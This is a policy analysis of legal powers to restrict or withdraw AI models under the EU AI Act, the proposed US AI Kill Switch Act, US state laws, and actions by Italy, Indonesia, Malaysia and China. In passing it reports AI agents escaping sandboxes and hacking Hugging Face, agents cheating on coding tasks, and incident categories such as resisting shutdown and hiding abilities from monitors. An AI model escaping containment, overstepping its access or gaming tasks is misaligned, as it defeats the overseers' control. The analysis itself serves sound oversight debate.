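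Under the regulation, a developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the file. These safeguards would not delay an urgent order.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The AI Act's duties are broad, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, that explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that they do.

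The safety chapter covers withdrawal more directly than most companies' own frameworks do. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only while they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must act, even if the model is already on sale. The listed actions include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary. But the code has the same weakness as the frameworks, because each company writes its own test of what is acceptable.

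The code also gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. If companies met these deadlines, the Commission would usually learn of an emergency in time to use its urgent powers.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents have been doing. A deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident does little good in such cases.

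Models released before August 2025, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply. Such delays are normal for products built before the rules existed, but this one gives the most time to older models, some of which have the weakest safeguards.

### Has the Commission used the power?

By early December 2026, the Commission had sent questions but had not asked any developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests, which went out in two sets in late August. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

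The Commission took a harder tone in September, after more reports of OpenAI agents getting out of their test environments. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and whether any had affected Europe. It had received their replies by November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

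It is disputed whether the act covers these incidents, because both companies' agents escaped during tests. The act has exemptions for research, and its preamble excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, as gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) explains. But developers of models with systemic risk must also assess risks that arise during development, and people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment. A company would have much more trouble claiming the exemption if its escaped model was already on sale in Europe.

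Withdrawal would be an odd remedy for these incidents anyway, because European customers would lose a model while OpenAI could keep testing it in the United States as before. A binding commitment about how the company isolates its tests would address the fault itself.

The Commission is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to examine one or two models closely, but the first requests alone went to more than 30 companies.

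### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

**Who is covered.** The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) reach only large commercial operators. A company must meet all of these conditions:

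1. It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a product that contains one.
2. It offers that system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
3. With its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

If "such technology" in the revenue condition means one particular model, a new model would have no revenue from the previous year, and no company would be covered for it until at least the following January. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when the government acted. Congress presumably means a company's revenue from all its large models together, but the bill should make that clear.

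The computing threshold could also stop covering older models, because the bill values computing power at the "prevailing" price without fixing a date. If that means the current price, a model that took $150 million of computing to develop would fall below the threshold once cloud prices had dropped by a third, though it would be just as capable. DHS would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that, so it could correct these problems without a new law.

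Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident to DHS within 15 days of learning of it. OpenAI's Control Room, which can stop the company's research systems within 35 seconds, would be a good start on the technical requirements if extended to the models customers use.

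The bill titles this part a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023, and the measures closely resemble theirs. A company could slow the model down, disable an ability, suspend the model, shut it down, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. These measures would apply when there was evidence of a credible risk, before any harm occurred. But DHS would only have to consider requiring them, and it would also have to consider whether they might disrupt critical infrastructure.

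**What counts as an incident.** An incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", red-teaming being deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or shuts it down
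- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last definition has no minimum level of harm. An agent that cheats on a coding task is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and Gray Swan found cheating common in some models. If customers see the same behavior in their own work, companies could have to send DHS a huge number of reports. An order would still have to be proportionate to the incident, so a faked test result is unlikely to get a model withdrawn.

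DHS could issue the order once it had determined, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident "has occurred". The company would have to preserve the weights and usage records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, and DHS would check. DHS would also have to explain the order to Congress, which Lutnick's letter to Anthropic didn't require anyone to do. Because the company would have to preserve the weights, it couldn't delete the model, the strongest form of withdrawal, at least at first. That seems right, because investigators would need the model to find out what went wrong.

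**Appeals.** The company would have 48 hours to petition DHS to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would have five days to decide, and if it did not respond, the petition would be denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill does not set an expiry date for an order or specify what a company must do to restore its model.

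**Fines.** Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just qualifies, with $500 million a year from the system, $20 million is more than fourteen times its daily revenue. But

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion

so a model that earns more than $7.3 billion a year would bring in more each day than the maximum fine. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, and few large companies would openly defy a judge.

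### Two gaps in the bill

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors claim that the bill addresses both that attack and the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As worded, the bill would probably not have let DHS issue an emergency order in either case.

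The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test of the models' hacking ability, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox, since the bill describes red-teaming as happening in a "controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the term covers the whole episode.

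The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, before either company disclosed the attack, so the sponsors seem to have written the exclusion with ordinary testing in mind. It makes sense for that purpose, because companies would have a reason to run easier tests if every alarming laboratory result counted as an incident. Congress could keep that protection and close the gap by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

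The Fable 5 case fails for a different reason. The sponsors' press release refers to models with "insufficient guardrails", but a jailbreak in which a model obeys a malicious user is hard to fit into any of the four definitions unless it leads to mass harm. Amazon's researchers also found their jailbreak by testing, so DHS would have had to wait for somebody to use it before acting.

The other gap is that coverage depends on hosted access. Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight model Kimi K2.7, might be covered for its own paid service if the service earned enough, but not for its downloadable files. A large cloud company that rents out an open-weight model could be covered, because the bill includes operators as well as developers. The company could stop running the model on its own servers, which would have helped a little with WizardLM-2, but the bill would not reach the hundreds of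 small hosts and private machines.

Rep. Ted Lieu said in an August interview republished by his office (2026) that Congress needed to pass the bill this year because advanced closed models were already hacking other companies. Open models may soon be able to do the same if they keep following a few months behind. When DHS updates the definitions, it would have to consider how a model's weights are made available, and it could use that to cover more open-weight developers.

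### The bill's progress

In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, after which the bill would have to start again. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18, which gives him more influence than he had in July.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. President Trump opposes most measures that might slow the AI industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring forecasts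 opportunities for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain. On December 4, AP reported no clear consensus on what a final law would contain, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

One obstacle is disagreement over whether a federal law should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill on AI oversight, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

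### What the states can do

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in a risky setting, so a smaller and more dangerous model might not be covered. The same objection applies to the $100 million threshold in Lieu's bill.

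SB 53, which California adopted a year later, mainly requires transparency. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let it order a model offline.

SB 53 does make a large developer's published framework enforceable, since breaking it can bring the same fine. If Anthropic had not dropped its de-deployment promise, California could have penalized it for breaking that promise by keeping a model on sale. The rule helps hold companies to their word, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

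New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

An Illinois law from August 2025 bans companies from offering therapy delivered by AI and limits licensed therapists to using AI for support tasks, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The state can use the law to shut down a therapy chatbot while the model behind it stays available for everything else. A rule about how AI is used may suit a harm like the one alleged against GPT-4o better than a rule about hacking or weapons, but it wouldn't cover a general chatbot that people choose to confide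 in.

State officials can also use older laws. In January 2026, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualized images made with its chatbot Grok.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone furthest in using an older law. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off ChatGPT there. The order relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a national authority temporarily limit a company's use of personal data.

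Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, had not told people it was collecting their data, produced false information about them and did not check users' ages.

In April, the Garante listed the changes OpenAI had to make, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI published more information about its use of data, gave people a way to object and added an age question for Italian users. ChatGPT came back on April 28, about four weeks after the block. The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. The company called the fine disproportionate.

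The block affected ChatGPT itself more than the underlying technology. Microsoft's Bing still offered a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, and people could reach ChatGPT by using a VPN to hide their location. Still, a month without Italian users was enough to get OpenAI to make some of the changes the Garante wanted in its handling of personal data.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was less cooperative. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked what personal data its chatbot collected and whether the data was stored in China. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On January 30, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

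After that order, there were no agreed terms for DeepSeek's return, because the company did not accept that it had to meet any conditions. The order also did not affect the downloadable weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, which Italian companies could still run on their own servers.

### Countries act against Grok

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were getting Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days of each other, using their powers over obscene and harmful online content. Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia at the start of February, after X had promised safeguards.

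Other governments opened investigations without blocking the tool. Ofcom investigated under Britain's online safety law, and the European Commission investigated under the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. Under pressure from several countries, X first limited image generation to paying subscribers and then stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but it kept the model running.

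The outrage over Grok also led to a new law, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum percentage for general-purpose models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the AI Office will enforce the ban. They need to show only that a system generates the banned images, not that a model poses a systemic risk, so these cases should be much quicker to prove.

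### China's provisions

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public on the mainland. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. They can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

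Beyond ordinary regulatory powers, China's Cybersecurity Law allows temporary emergency measures with the State Council's approval, such as restricting network communications in a particular area, to protect national security or respond to a major security incident. Such a restriction could stop people in the area from reaching a hosted model, along with much else on the internet.

The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public, so they largely don't cover a developer that only publishes weights or uses a model in-house. They do cover a business that builds a public chatbot on those weights. China can therefore control its domestic services tightly while its companies release weights that nobody abroad can recall.

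### How the regimes compare

| Regime | What officials must show | Speed | Ways to challenge it | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No deadline, probably months | EU courts, but a lawsuit doesn't suspend the measure by itself | Developers are covered, copies out of reach |
| EU, urgent measures | An apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage | Possibly days | EU courts, on the same terms | As above |
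| US, AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | That an incident has already happened | As soon as practicable after the order | Petition within 48 hours, court within 60 days | Mostly not covered, apart from large hosts |
| Italy, privacy law | An apparent breach of data protection rules | Two days for DeepSeek | Italian courts | Only the developer's own service |
| China, 2023 rules | A refusal to correct a violation, or a serious one | No fixed timetable | Administrative review or a lawsuit | Only public services built on them |

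The proposed US power is the slowest to become available because officials must wait for an incident, but it may then be the fastest to use. The EU's urgent power lets officials act against a risk before anyone has suffered harm, but they must connect the risk to a breach of the rules.

The EU's approach is better for a serious jailbreak, because the point of withdrawing the model is to prevent an attack, but the US test is better when an agent gets out of control even though its developer followed every rule, since there may be no breach to cite. A good law would probably accept either kind of evidence and require a stronger case the longer the model stays offline.

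An EU order would be easier to carry out than the US order of June 2026, because it would depend on where customers are. A developer can usually tell which country a request comes from, as OpenAI did in Italy, but not the user's nationality. But people outside Europe, including attackers, would keep their access.

### The arguments over a shutdown power

In the sponsors' press release, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports the AI Kill Switch Act by pointing out that no US law guarantees that a developer can switch off its own model. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues there that control helps business, because customers will trust agents that somebody can stop. The requirement that developers maintain this ability seems hard to oppose. Developers of hosted models already have most of it, and a company that could not turn off its own product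 would be in trouble even without a law.

The power to order a withdrawal is more contentious. Trump has objected to anything that could hinder an industry he considers essential to competing with other countries, and he has encouraged companies to police themselves. A shutdown also harms customers who didn't cause the fault, and attackers can often switch to another model. The Fable 5 episode helps critics argue both points.

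It also makes them worry about abuse. Several people suspected that the June order was a response to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, and a new statute would give another political appointee the power to shut down models. Supporters can answer that the government has already shut down a model without such a law. Under the bill, officials would at least have to identify an incident, consult two other agencies, report to Congress and defend the order in court. An administration determined to punish a company might still prefer export controls, which the bill would leave in place.

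In Europe, the dispute is as much about trade as safety. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to the tension. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement. Recalling a leading American model would be a major diplomatic event, so the Commission is probably more likely to settle for binding commitments.

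Both sides have paid little attention to how a withdrawn model comes back. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor Article 93 sets conditions for lifting an order. The best precedent is Italy's handling of ChatGPT. Within two weeks of blocking it, the Garante had told OpenAI what to change and by when, and Italians got the service back once OpenAI had made enough of the changes. This is easier when the problem is a privacy notice than when a model has hacked another company. But a law could still require officials to publish their conditions within a fixed number of days, and let the order lapse if they don't.
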